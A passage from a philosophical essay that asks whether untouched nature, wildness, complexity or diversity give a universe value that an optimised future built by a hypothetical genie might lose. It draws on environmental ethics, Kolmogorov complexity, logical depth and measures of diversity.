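The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Schwitzgebel doesn't defend. He says he has only stated his view vividly, in the hope that the reader already shares it, and has no argument against someone who prefers the rock. In *The intrinsic value of self knowledge* (2015), he tried a similar exercise, imagining an alien culture with and without self-knowledge to see whether the universe seemed better or worse. He conceded that the results reveal only what he regards as valuable. Relying on a judgment like this is reasonable, since every justification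 has to stop somewhere, but it leaves him with little to say to anyone whose judgment differs.

Schwitzgebel had already imagined one such person, the Pessimist, in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* (2023). The Pessimist prefers the sterile rock because it has the least suffering and vice. Schwitzgebel replies by appealing to the value of flourishing lives, though he thinks suffering might easily equal or exceed pleasure. He also says it would be a loss if something wiped out a planet rich in life or stopped that life from starting. An asteroid could do either, so this loss, unlike the last man's crime, can't be explained by anyone's bad character.

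A sentientist can accept most steps in the sequence because they add creatures that can feel, but the step from bare rock to microbes does not. Schwitzgebel's 2023 version explicitly ranks simple life above sterility, but people might agree only because microbes could evolve into something more interesting. If the planet's star were going to destroy it before the microbes could evolve, it would be much harder to see why the planet is better than bare rock.

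The case for valuing lifeless nature is even weaker. In 2015 Schwitzgebel wrote that he didn't care about seas of iron in a planet's core unless they affected the inhabitants, and in 2026 he gave an empty void little or no value. If he is right about both, nearly all the value of an untouched universe comes from its living planets, which may be very rare.

His ranking also puts a planet with art, games and philosophy above one with only wild animals and plants. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to think a living planet is worth something, but not to think it is a model of the best possible world. However, Schwitzgebel's thinkers seem to live among the reefs and rainforests. He adds a civilisation to a wild planet and never asks whether the planet would still be better than the wild one if the civilisation had used up everything wild. An optimised future might well do that, so his sequence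 omits the comparison most relevant to the genie's owner.

### Whether value needs somebody

All these judgments would be mistaken if nothing could be good or bad in a place without anyone in it. Welfarists believe that nothing can be, and they can explain the plainest examples of good and bad, such as joy and agony, without supposing that rocks or trees have value of their own. Mannison believed it too, because he thought that a world without valuers automatically has no values.

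Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), object to any attempt to win this dispute by definition. Ordinary usage doesn't restrict "value" to human beings, so anyone who proposes a narrower meaning is making a substantial claim and has to argue for it. This puts Mannison in the same position as Schwitzgebel, since each begins with a judgment that the other would reject.

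Even if value needs valuers, they may not have to be present. Elliot suggested that a thing can have value as long as someone values it at some time, before, during or after its existence. On this account, a person alive today can give value to a forest that outlives humanity. The lifeless cosmos never contains anyone, so it has no value unless the attitudes of people outside that imagined universe count. This difficulty does not arise for the genie's owner, who exists and can value a galaxy that nobody will ever visit.

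Weber (2017) argues in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man* that Routley's example faces a dilemma. If the last man is too close to ordinary human concerns, the case can't show that nature has value apart from them. If he is too far from them, words like "valuable" lose their meaning. The same dilemma may also apply to Schwitzgebel's distant planet, which he fills with recognisable counterparts of things people love on Earth.

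Toby Svoboda goes further and argues that people can never be justified in attributing intrinsic value to nature, because they can never have evidence of it. Pho and Thompson (2023), in *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism*, reply that this leaves us uncertain at most. They try to justify the attribution by combining that uncertainty with reason to think that some natural things would have intrinsic value if anything did. A one in ten chance that an unseen forest has value for its own sake would give the forest some expected value, but the amount could be tiny or enormous, depending on how valuable the forest would be if it had any value at all.

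### Weak and strong intrinsic value

Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, thinks that much of the disagreement about intrinsic value comes from defining it too demandingly. On a "Kantian" conception, things with intrinsic value have moral standing, so people can owe them duties. On a "Moorean" conception, intrinsic value is objective, belongs to states of affairs and depends only on their internal properties. Morrow proposes a third, "weak" conception, on which intrinsic value is value that isn't instrumental. A painting can have weak intrinsic value even though nobody owes it anything. So can biodiversity, which Morrow takes to mean roughly the number and variety of species.

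Morrow gives several reasons for attributing weak intrinsic value to biodiversity. Biodiversity is complex, irreplaceable and intellectually interesting, and people often value such things for their own sake. Many people sincerely value biodiversity in that way, and their attitude seems admirable, not harmful. Ignoring it would be unfair when public decisions already take many other disputed values into account. Overvaluing something is also morally safer than undervaluing it. Morrow doesn't think any of these reasons is conclusive alone, but thinks that together they put the burden of proof on those who deny that biodiversity has intrinsic value.

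This works better for conservation policy than for unseen planets. Fairness to people who value rainforests is a good reason to consider rainforests in public decisions, but it doesn't show that a rainforest nobody has heard of makes the universe better. Morrow's definition covers things that are "valuable or valued", which lets people with different theories of value agree by leaving this question open. The genie's owner could accept weak intrinsic value and still not know whether the lifeless cosmos is worth anything.

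The appeal to moral safety is also less convincing at a larger scale. Morrow says that overvaluing nature may bring practical hardship without being a moral error. That is plausible for a nature reserve, but leaving a galaxy alone could mean giving up an immense number of happy lives, which many welfarists would consider a very serious moral error.

Newman (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who make strong claims about nature's intrinsic value. *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments* responds to the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists said that their profession has a responsibility to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. Newman complains that ecologists often say such things without defending them. If they mean only that people value ecosystems for their own sake, Newman agrees, but this gives only indirect reasons to protect ecosystems. Destroying an ecosystem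 may wrong the people who value it, as destroying a painting may wrong those who love it, without wronging the ecosystem.

Ecologists who want duties that bind everyone, including people who don't care about nature, need something stronger. They could try to extend the usual grounds of moral standing, such as sentience or interests, to ecosystems, but Newman argues that ecosystems have none of these. A lake can function well or badly without being better or worse off. They could instead say that ecosystem integrity is a separate basic value, but they would then have to explain what to do when it conflicts with other values, as when a strict reserve stops an Indigenous community from hunting in the forest it has lived in for generations.

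Newman makes a good case that ecosystems can't be wronged. Newman also ties objective value to moral standing, but Morrow's distinction allows something to have objective value without moral standing, so unseen nature could still be good. Moore thought his beautiful world was objectively better than the ugly one, but he didn't think that it had interests or that anyone owed it a duty. Comparing futures only requires that one can be better than another in this sense, so an untouched galaxy might be better than a tiled one even if nobody can wrong a galaxy.

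A defender of nature still has to say what makes it better, and Newman rejects several popular answers. Calling an ecosystem natural or rare describes it without showing that it is good. Producing valuable animals makes an ecosystem useful, but not valuable in itself. And a whole doesn't automatically have the value of its parts.

Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, defends Routley's position partly by making it more modest. Nearly everyone already accepts that something has intrinsic value, if only pleasure or human life, so the dispute is about which other things have it. Extending intrinsic value to nature also does not make every natural thing infinitely valuable. If each of a hundred lives had infinite value, saving all of them would be no better than saving one. Hyde quotes Routley's remark that value seems to be spread patchily across the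 universe, like yellowness.

If so, "nature" is too broad a category to set a minimum standard by itself. A coral reef, a bare moon and a cloud of hydrogen could be worth very different amounts. The genie's owner would need to know what makes the reef more valuable than the moon. The reason can't be that nobody made the reef, because nobody made the moon either.

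## Whether it matters that nobody made it

Nobody made reefs or moons, so the lack of a maker can't explain why a reef is worth more than a moon, but it might explain why each is worth more than a perfect copy of it. Several environmental philosophers think part of nature's value comes from its origin, though they were mostly arguing about mines and forests, not galaxies.

### A perfect copy of a forest

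*Faking Nature* (Elliot, 1982) describes a company that wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. The company agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness and promises to rebuild them exactly afterwards, so that any loss of value will be temporary. Elliot calls this claim the restoration thesis. Real restorations usually fall well short, and he advises environmentalists to say so because it is their most persuasive reply. But to see whether anything would be missing even from a perfect restoration, he assumes that the company has the technology to carry one out.

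If the dunes were valuable only for their plants, animals and rock formations, nothing would be lost once these were fully restored. Anyone who still objects has to name something that no restoration can bring back. Elliot suggests naturalness, by which he means roughly that people have not modified the place. He compares it with the origin of other objects. A council engineer who needs to lay sewer pipes offers to replace a fragile garden sculpture with a replica that no expert could detect. Someone who was promised a Vermeer receives an exact copy of a lost one. The owner of a beautiful carving learns that somebody killed a person to get the bone. In each case the object's origin gives the owner reason to value it less, even though it looks no different.

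The carving is the least helpful of these, because the murder was wrong whatever anyone did with the bone. The other two concern works of art. Part of judging a painting is judging what the painter achieved, and a sand dune has no maker whose achievement we could judge. Elliot admits this difference but thinks that knowing a landscape's origins also informs our view of it. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash for its straight, evenly spaced trees, but valued it less after learning that it was a replanting of burnt forest. An expert would have seen at once that it was replanted, though, so the story doesn't test whether origins matter when the copy is perfect.

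In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light (1998) rejects the comparison with forgery and argues that malicious restoration should be treated separately from other restoration. The mining company uses its copy as an excuse for destroying the original, which may explain much of the hostility to it. People who replant a forest their grandparents felled are not passing anything off as genuine.

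Elliot's best example doesn't involve a forger. John, who loves wilderness, is happy in a machine that simulates a hike, among plastic trees, and in a living forest that, unknown to him, stands on restored strip-mined land. Elliot thinks the living forest is incomparably better than the plastic one but still less than John wanted. If Elliot is right, value can disappear without anyone noticing, which would have to be true for origin to matter in galaxies that nobody visits. Mannison accused Elliot of inferring that a thing has value from the fact that people value it. Elliot denies making that inference in *The Value of Wild Nature* (1983). Still, the example offers little to persuade a reader who thinks John has lost nothing.

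### What an optimiser cannot copy

Elliot didn't discuss optimisation, but his view has a direct consequence for it:

1. Untouched nature is valuable partly because nobody deliberately made it.
2. An optimiser deliberately makes whatever it arranges.
3. So nothing an optimiser arranges has that part of nature's value, however closely it resembles the original.

Better technology cannot produce something that nobody made. Baum and Owe's genie could copy a rainforest atom for atom, but the copy would still have a maker.

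The genie can still leave a rainforest alone. Elliot considers the objection that a national park is already an artefact, since only deliberate policy keeps the loggers out. He replies that the forest's causal continuity with its past is what matters, and a boundary doesn't interrupt it. An optimisation criterion can therefore include wildness, but the genie can satisfy that part only by leaving places alone, because rearranging them destroys the value of their wildness.

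Let *F* be the value of a region's features if everyone leaves it alone, *F′* their value after optimisation, and *O* the extra value the region has because nobody made it. The argument implies only that *O* is above zero, not how large it is. If these values simply add up, optimising the region is an improvement whenever *F′* − *F* is greater than *O*. Elliot treats naturalness as one consideration among several. He grants that disease is natural and bad, and that turning an utterly barren landscape into something richer may be good. An optimised future could therefore lose everything Elliot cares about in a region and still be far better than what was there before.

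### Why a maker would make things worse

Elliot says more about whether origin matters than about why the absence of a maker should be good. Eric Katz, an American environmental philosopher, offers an explanation. In *Artefacts and Functions*, Katz (1993) argues that an artefact exists only because somebody had a purpose for it, whereas natural things have no built-in function. Mountain lions keep deer numbers down, but nobody designed them to. Katz then borrows Kant's principle that we must never treat persons merely as means. He argues that natural things can be ends in themselves because they exist apart from our plans, while artefacts are always means to something. In his view, redesigning nature is a form of domination because it stops natural things from following their own course. This applies even to a forest that someone plants solely to replicate a natural one.

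On that view, an optimised cosmos would be the most complete domination imaginable. But Katz allows that human infants may result from intention and purpose without being artefacts. This exception matters a great deal for optimised futures, because the people of the varied civilisation would have lives and ends of their own even if someone had planned their existence. They would be no more tools than a planned child is. Katz's argument is therefore stronger against replacing a forest with a replica than against replacing it with people.

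Hailwood (2000), in *The Value of Nature's Otherness*, argues that nature is valuable because it is other than us and indifferent to our purposes. This otherness extends beyond wilderness to the weather, the insects on a street corner, and the works of any intelligent non-human creatures. Hailwood counts the inclusion of those works as an advantage over Elliot's naturalness, which is hard to apply to animals that have plans and cultures. On a cosmic scale it looks more like a drawback, because a galaxy that aliens had tiled with hedonium would be as other to us as before. Anyone who thinks that something would have been lost must object to deliberate design in general, not just to human design.

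Hailwood also points out that something can be other only if somebody exists, at some time, for it to be other to. This excludes the lifeless cosmos, much as Elliot's appeal to past and future valuers did. Otherness can give people a reason to leave distant galaxies alone, but it can't make a universe in which nobody ever existed better than the one they live in.

### Napoleon's hat

Two forests that match atom for atom can still differ in final value, as the dead parent's letter and its forgery do. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of Napoleon's hat. People prize the hat because Napoleon owned it, and an identical hat from the same workshop would not be a substitute. *A Distinction in Value* makes the same point about a dress of Princess Diana's. A wish to feel connected with Diana may explain why someone came to value the dress, but it doesn't follow that they value it only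 as a means to that feeling.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that nearly all the standard examples fail. The dress matters because Diana's life mattered, and it would have a different value if she had been a villain, so its value derives from the value of her life. Philosophers have explained final value as value that doesn't derive from the value of anything else, as what it is fitting to care about for its own sake, or as what contributes directly to the value of the world. Tucker argues that derivative value fits none of these accounts, and calls the dress's value sentimental.

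Untouched wilderness seems to escape this objection. The hat is valuable because of Napoleon's importance. A forest's value depends on people having stayed away, but not on how important they were, and it would be worth no less if they had all been villains. So wilderness may be a better example of final value than the hat that made the idea familiar.

The dispute matters less than it seems to when ranking whole universes. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties. Whether a forest had a maker depends on things outside the forest, but the forest and any maker are both parts of one universe, so containing an unmade forest is an internal property of that universe. A philosopher who accepts only intrinsic value can therefore still rank a universe with the original forest above one with the copy. Hailwood resists assigning the value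 to a whole that includes us, because this loses the sense that nature stands apart from us. Valuing the whole may be the wrong attitude for a visitor to a forest, but the genie's owner only needs to rank universes.

### Whether people are part of nature

Humans evolved, so perhaps whatever they build is natural too. "Nature" would then exclude nothing, not even a galaxy full of hedonium, and couldn't serve as a standard. Katz replies that computers evolve only metaphorically, since people redesign them, while natural selection shapes living things. In *Refocusing Ecocentrism*, Hettinger and Throop (1999) add that only human actions are fully open to moral assessment, and that people can change nature faster and on a larger scale than any other single species. None of these claims requires denying evolution.

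Steven Vogel, an environmental philosopher, attacks the distinction by arguing that nobody fully controls an artefact. Weeds grow through the floor of an abandoned shopping mall, and its materials decay in ways its builders never planned. Vogel concludes that every artefact is wild. Katz answers that if "wild" applies equally to a remote rainforest and a plastic fork, the word no longer marks any difference. That seems right, but Vogel has still shown that having a maker is different from being under control.

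Val Plumwood objected to treating humanity and nature as separate realms, one ranked above the other, because this denies how much people depend on the rest of the living world. Woodrooffe (2011), in *Where the Wild Things Are*, thinks this objection defeats Katz's and Holmes Rolston's definitions of wilderness. Woodrooffe prefers Plumwood's definition, under which non-human things can make a place wild even amid some human development. But Plumwood doesn't want to merge humanity and nature either. Hailwood reports her warning that someone who can't tell themselves apart from the biosphere might assume its interests are the same as their own.

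The history of real landscapes makes it even harder to defend a sharp line between what people made and what they didn't. J. Baird Callicott wrote that in 1492 Antarctica was the only land mass that was true wilderness. Kyle Whyte objects that calling American landscapes wild erases the Indigenous peoples who had long managed them.

Hettinger and Throop treat wildness as a matter of degree. A thing is wild to the extent that people haven't influenced, altered or controlled it. Their examples run from an air-conditioned building through a weedy car park, a garden, a tree farm and a national park to a wilderness area. They also think people already care how wild a thing is. For example, visitors to Yellowstone would think less of the Old Faithful geyser if they learned that park staff put soap in it to regulate its eruptions.

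These disputes matter far more on Earth than elsewhere, since humans have not altered other galaxies. But if wildness comes in degrees, optimised futures can have some too. The happiness-tiled cosmos would have almost none, because somebody would have specified every part of it. The varied civilisation could be full of music, slang and friendships that nobody planned, even if somebody had planned the conditions in which they arose.

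### Making something wild

Rewilding means restoring a place, often by bringing back beavers or wolves, and then leaving it to run itself. In the 2023 article *The rewilding paradox*, Katz argues that the idea is paradoxical in two ways. People interfere with nature to create a place free of interference, and even the thought of a wilderness free of human meaning is a human thought.

The main example in *What the Heck Cattle Have to Do with Environmentalism* (Katz, 2024) is the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve on land reclaimed from the sea in the 1960s. Managers stocked it with horses and with Heck cattle, a breed developed in the 1920s and 1930s to resemble the extinct aurochs. They have since culled animals and fed starving ones in hard winters. Katz concludes that rewilding is one more way of managing nature for human ends and, in an intentionally provocative passage, compares it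 with Nazi plans to recreate an Aryan landscape in eastern Europe. The comparison is relevant to the motives of some past projects, but it doesn't show that a reserve is any less wild.

Booth (2025), in *Herding Katz*, replies to both paradoxes. If applying human concepts to a forest cancelled its wildness, ancient forests would lose theirs too, yet Katz wants to preserve those as wild places. In reply to the charge of interference, Booth distinguishes two senses of "wildness". Diachronic wildness belongs to a particular forest that has followed its own course over time, and nobody can restore it after a break. Synchronic wildness is how free a place is from control now, whatever happened before, and people can increase it by stepping back, as they have by banning fishing in the marine reserve at Lamlash Bay in Scotland. Booth adopts Hailwood's comparison of rewilding to freeing a long-held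 captive, not reanimating a corpse. The captive never gets the lost years back but is much freer than before.

Booth has the stronger case here, partly because Katz now accepts that human control is a matter of degree. The two still disagree about how long a place's human origin continues to matter. Katz says a rewilded place will always follow a different path because of how it started. Hettinger and Throop agree that the human link in the causal chain is permanent, but think human influence can "wash out". People stripped Dartmoor of its trees at least six hundred years ago, and it is wilder now than it would be if they had done so fifty years ago. A volcano that buries a landscape in lava can restore its wildness almost at once.

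Booth's distinction also limits the argument that an optimiser can't copy wildness, because that argument holds only for the diachronic kind. The genie could start life on a billion dead planets and never touch them again. After a few hundred million years, they would be full of creatures that nobody designed.

The American philosopher Rolston might consider those planets a great success. Hettinger and Throop report that he regards "systemic value", the ability of ecosystems to create value, as the most important value in nature. McFarland (2023), in *Ecocentrism is Underspecified*, similarly bases rewilding on respect for the creative potential of "self-willed" evolution. Newman objects that producing valuable animals makes an ecosystem useful, not valuable in itself. That objection applies here unless the creating is good for its own sake. If it is, a billion planets would do far more of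 it than one, so valuing natural processes could be a reason to spread them rather than leave the universe as it is. To avoid that conclusion, one must hold that the processes have to begin without help, which brings back Elliot's concern with origins.

If the genie chose each planet's first microbes because it could foresee exactly which animals they would lead to, it would have designed the animals by a slow method. The planets are wild only if the genie doesn't control what they turn into, and then it can't guarantee that they will be beautiful, happy or good in any other way.

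### A moon and a rainforest

A moon that no spacecraft has visited is wilder than any rainforest on Earth, because people have changed the climate in which every rainforest grows. If wildness adds the same amount of value to whatever has it, the moon gains at least as much value from wildness as the rainforest does. Most of the value of wildness would then belong to lifeless rock and gas, because there is so much of it.

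Katz wants to include lifeless things, and says the important division is between artefacts and natural things, living or not. But he says domination is bad because it prevents growth and self-realisation, and he grants that rocks and canyons don't grow or realise themselves. He counts them as parts of larger systems that are independent of us. A river in a living valley fits that description better than a barren moon does.

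Hailwood accepts the implication more readily. The philosopher Keekok Lee argued against making Mars habitable partly on the grounds that we depend on nature, since Mars helps to keep the inner solar system in balance. Hailwood replies that we don't depend on one small rock near Olympus Mons, although the rock exists as independently of us as Mars does. He therefore drops dependence from the argument, which leaves the rock with the same claim to respect as the planet. This is consistent, but few people will believe that crushing the rock would destroy much of value.

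Hettinger and Throop suggest a more plausible account, on which wildness mainly changes the value of a thing's other features, so that beauty, for example, is worth more when it is wild. Adding large numbers of genetically engineered organisms to an ecosystem would increase its biodiversity, but they don't think this would make it better. They give no formula, but a simple one captures part of the idea. Let a region's value be *F*(1 + *kw*), where *F* is the value of its features, *w* runs from 0 for complete control to 1 for complete wildness, and *k* is how much wildness matters. If *k* is 1, a wholly wild rainforest whose features are worth 10 has a value of 20, and an exact replica under full control has a value of 10. A moon whose features are worth nothing has no value, however wild it is. The formula leaves out Hettinger and Throop's bolder claim that wildness can turn something neutral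 or even bad into something good, but it fits their remark that Antarctica isn't necessarily more valuable than the Amazon because it is wilder, and it fits Elliot's willingness to improve barren land.

Rarity also counts against the moon. Hettinger and Throop think that wildness had little or no value of its own ten thousand years ago, when there was so much of it, and that it has become precious as people have taken over the planet. They notice that the solar system is still full of wild places, which might lead to a different conclusion, but they set this aside as an inappropriate context. It is the right context for the genie's owner. If wildness is worth more when it is scarce, it is worth least in a universe that nobody has touched, so optimising the first galaxy sacrifices almost nothing, while optimising the last one might sacrifice a great deal.

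A defender of the untouched universe can deny that rarity makes wildness more valuable, but must then accept that the first farmers destroyed as much of that value with each field as a developer does today. And if wildness works by multiplying the value of other features, it can't make a universe good unless some of those features are already good.

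## Complexity and diversity as the source of nature's value

People often cite complexity and diversity as what is good about wild nature. A coral reef has much more of both than a bare moon, although nobody made either. Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, and Environmental Ethics*, appeals to the common intuition that a rainforest makes the world better through its beauty, its richness and the depth of its species, whether or not it benefits people. If this intuition is right, a defender of nature can explain why the reef is worth more than the moon, and why filling a galaxy with copies of one thing would seem a poor use of it. But the obvious definitions of complexity and diversity would rank a burst of static above the rainforest.

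### Long descriptions

One way to define complexity is by length of description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print the string and stop. The choice of computer makes only a limited difference, because any such computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. The measure also applies to forests and galaxies if a string can describe them. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

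A tiled galaxy has low Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program that produces it needs little more than a description of one tile and an instruction to repeat it, and even a count of 10<sup>40</sup> tiles takes only about 133 bits to write. A defender of nature would welcome this result, but a rainforest is also full of repetition. The cells of a tree carry nearly the same DNA, and its leaves follow a common plan. A hot gas made from the same atoms has far less regularity, and a typical state of it takes much longer to describe, so maximising Kolmogorov complexity would favour turning the forest into gas.

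The natural universe as a whole might score even lower than the forest. If simple laws and a simple starting point generate everything that happens, a short program could in principle print the universe's entire history. Real chance in the laws would lengthen the program, because it would have to record the outcome of each chance event. Without chance, a part of the universe could be more complex than the whole. For example, a short program can print every possible page of text, but printing one particular page usually takes a program about as long as the page. The genie could therefore make a simple universe more complex on this measure by destroying most of it at random.

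### Long histories

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposes a different measure, logical depth, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object's logical depth is roughly how long the shortest program that produces it takes to run. Bennett agrees that coin tosses are trivial and unorganised despite their high Kolmogorov complexity. Living things, on this view, contain evidence of a long and eventful history.

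A million 1s are shallow because the short program that prints them finishes quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program more or less contains the list and only has to copy it out. Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics* gives the first million digits of π as an example of a deep string. A short program can produce them, but only after a lot of calculation.

The exact definition also accounts for programs slightly longer than the shortest. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be compressed by at least *s* bits. Bennett treats those *s* bits as ad hoc assumptions. Explaining a fossil by supposing that its atoms happened to fall into place takes very few steps but requires a vast number of coincidences.

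Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. For example, a flask of sterile nutrient won't quickly turn into a bacterial culture by itself. Adding a single bacterium greatly increases the organised complexity in the flask, which then hardly changes as that bacterium multiplies into billions.

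Logical depth also avoids the problem of the simple universe, because a universe with a short description can still contain deep things. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in Earth's history with the random-looking output of a deterministic rule. The organisms in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, yet they would be about as deep as ours.

Depth belongs to an object as it is now, so it is not an origin-based value, even though it concerns how long a thing took to produce. It measures the object's most plausible history, which may differ from its real one. An atom-for-atom replica of a rainforest is exactly as deep as the original, even if the genie made it in an afternoon. Deep processes are slow, but the genie can work quickly because it has a deep original to copy.

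Depth is difficult to measure. Proving that an object is deep is possible but takes enormous effort, and no general method can prove that one is shallow. Researchers can still make estimates. *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth* proposes judging an ecosystem by how difficult it is to generate and how long that takes. It illustrates the method on Daisyworld, a type of simulation based on the idea that life helps to regulate its planet.

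### Whether depth is good

In a talk, *Computation and Civilization* (Bennett, 2013), Bennett went further and proposed depth as a measure of good. A good deed would add to the complexity of the universe by building something hard to replace. Genomes, ecosystems, books and complicated feelings would all have value, and destroying the last member of a species would be especially bad because it would destroy information that exists nowhere else. Bennett rejected the simpler idea that natural things are good and artificial things bad, because he saw no reason to honour the creations of every species except humans.

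Bennett raises two difficulties. The first is that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. Bennett answers that we should average over its consequences, since the bomb at Hiroshima permanently destroyed a great many thoughts, relationships and artefacts. The second is that copies add almost no depth, whereas many happy people seem much better than one. Bennett replies that people's experiences barely overlap. That is reasonable for humans as they are, but it gives no reason to make a second copy of a happy person. An audience member asked whether each tree is unique too, which would mean that beavers do great evil. Bennett guessed that individuality fades away somewhere between humans and bacteria.

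Vidal and Delahaye develop the proposal into a system with three duties: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to promote whatever preserves or augments it. The duty to augment implies that existing nature is not the limit. They also show that the total depends heavily on how one adds up. If *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are identical and *LD* stands for logical depth, then *LD*(*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>) is about the same as *LD*(*C*<sub>1</sub>), but *LD*(*C*<sub>1</sub>) + *LD*(*C*<sub>2</sub>) is twice as much. They discuss five ways to combine the depths of different parts of the world and don't choose between them. Measuring the depth of the whole makes a second tile nearly worthless to the genie's owner. Adding up the depths of the separate parts makes 10<sup>40</sup> tiles worth 10<sup>40</sup> times as much as one, so tiling becomes attractive again.

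The tile itself might also be very deep. "The arrangement of a kilogram of matter that feels best" is a short description, but finding that arrangement could take more computation than evolution has done on Earth. If so, a single tile of hedonium might be deeper than the whole biosphere, and lack of depth would be a reason to object only to the repetition of the tile.

There are also deep things that hardly anyone would value so highly. Vidal and Delahaye cite the record of Bitcoin transactions as a deep object, and seem to regard this as a point in favour of their theory. But a record can be hard to recompute without being worth much for its own sake, as can the digits of π. Fragments are also a problem. Bennett notes that a small piece of a system can contain evidence of the depth of the whole, and that even one DNA molecule carries evidence of a long history. A freezer of tissue samples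 might then preserve much of a rainforest's depth after the forest had gone. Depth explains why noise is not the sort of complexity that matters, but it doesn't seem to be what makes a forest good.

### Variety that hangs together

The older idea of organic unity comes from thinking about art. Kelly traces it to Plato, who said that a speech should be put together like a living creature, with parts that suit one another and the whole. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used it as a general account of intrinsic value. On his account, a thing has more organic unity the more diverse its materials are and the more tightly it unifies them. Static has plenty of variety but no unity, while a tiled cosmos has a dull kind of unity and hardly any variety. A rainforest has both, since thousands of species depend on one another for food, shelter and pollination.

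The environmental philosopher Peter Miller applied a similar idea to nature in 1982 under the name "richness", and others have turned it into a complete theory of value. In *Richness Theory* (Mikkelson, 2014), everything has some intrinsic value, which depends on how varied and harmonious it is internally. Kelly's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of the Good*, defines richness as variety that suggests a unified explanation in terms of laws. By this definition, a universe in which a few laws produce galaxies, weather and orchids is richer because its explanation is so short, whereas it would score low on Kolmogorov complexity for the same reason.

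Kelly thinks that richness is the only basic value. If one good is worth exactly twice as much as another, something should explain the ratio, and the best explanation would be that the first has twice as much of some shared property. Kelly compares this with physics, where being able to measure very different forces against each other encouraged people to look for a common source. The comparison gives a reason to look for a single basic value, but not to expect to find one. Pain is also a problem for this view, because an agonising illness can be as intricate and well integrated as good health.

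Mikkelson draws strongly environmentalist conclusions. In Mikkelson's view, a human being has more intrinsic value than just about any other organism, but about ten million wild species contribute most of the richness of Earth's ecosystem, and each extinction reduces the ecosystem's variety and harmony. Mikkelson therefore wants humanity to shrink its demands by the year 3000 to around 10% of what the biosphere can supply. This advice depends on people and wild species competing for the same planet. A lifeless planet has no species to displace, so the same theory seems to favour bringing life there.

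Suppose value is variety multiplied by unity, each scored from 0 to 10. Random static scores 10 × 0 and an endless array of identical tiles scores 0 × 10, so neither has any value. A rainforest might score 8 × 7, or 56. Under this theory, a designed world could score higher, such as 9 × 9, or 81.

### Counting kinds

Diversity is easier to measure than unity, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* entry reports that even biodiversity has no agreed definition. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, begin with Andy Stirling's definition, which has three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the members are spread among them, and disparity is how much the categories differ.

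Ecologists often combine variety and balance into an effective number of types. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the shares of the different types, one version is 1/(*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + …). The sum in the brackets is the chance that two objects drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, are of the same type.

| How 100 objects divide | Number of types | Effective number |
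|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 |
| 99 of one type and 1 of another | 2 | 1.02 |
| 50 of each of two types | 2 | 2 |
| All different | 100 | 100 |

The untouched universe can score badly on diversity. By mass, its ordinary matter is roughly three-quarters hydrogen and one-quarter helium, which gives an effective number of 1.6 elements. But if every differently shaped pebble counts as its own type, a field of rubble gets the highest possible score. So diversity, like Kolmogorov complexity, can be highest for noise, and anyone who values it must say which differences matter.

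Measuring disparity, or how much things differ, helps a little. *Valuing Diversity* (Livermore, 2024) describes an index by the economist Martin Weitzman. To calculate it, one starts with any member of a group, repeatedly adds the remaining member closest to those already chosen, and sums the distances. If two ant species are 1 unit apart and a monkey is 10 units from either, the two ants score 1, while an ant and a monkey score 10. Identical tiles score 0, however many there are. An optimiser could still exploit the index by making trivial variations, because a billion lives that each add 0.001 score a million.

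### A capsule, a box and a genie

None of these measures shows that diversity is good. Baum and Owe use three thought experiments to test whether it is, starting from Thomas Aquinas's remark that although an angel may be better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone.

In Baum and Owe's first case, the universe is about to vanish, and humanity can save three objects in an indestructible space capsule that nobody will ever open. Baum and Owe would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. Because this preference might reflect the objects' connection with human civilisation, as with Napoleon's hat, they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which are known only to differ from each other. They still prefer one of each, even if a random process chooses the objects, and conclude that diversity sometimes has intrinsic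 value.

Using unknown objects removes the link with civilisation but introduces uncertainty. People who know nothing about three options usually choose a mix to reduce their risk, and conservationists have long defended biodiversity as a form of insurance. Insurance is useless in a capsule that nobody will open, but the habit of wanting it may still influence people's answers. The preference for diversity is also weaker evidence when the contents are bad. If the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, Baum and Owe tentatively think it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain.

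Their second case is a box that makes whatever goes into it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. They are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of diversity, but on balance they favour maximising it. They suspect that a moderate amount appeals to people because too much diversity causes practical problems, offends their taste, or is more than human minds can take in.

The box also shows that "as diverse as possible" is ambiguous. If it gave everyone on Earth a second language, it could invent an unrelated language for each person, create one huge family of related languages, or make some languages common and others rare. Baum and Owe want diversity in the overall pattern as well as in its parts. For 100 objects, they would choose between 80 and 90 types rather than 100, so that some types have more members than others. For example, 75 types might appear once, six twice, three three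 times and one four times, which makes 85 types and an effective number of types of about 70. Similarly, they would connect all the members of a group of three, but would leave out some connections in a large group so that its members differ in how connected they are.

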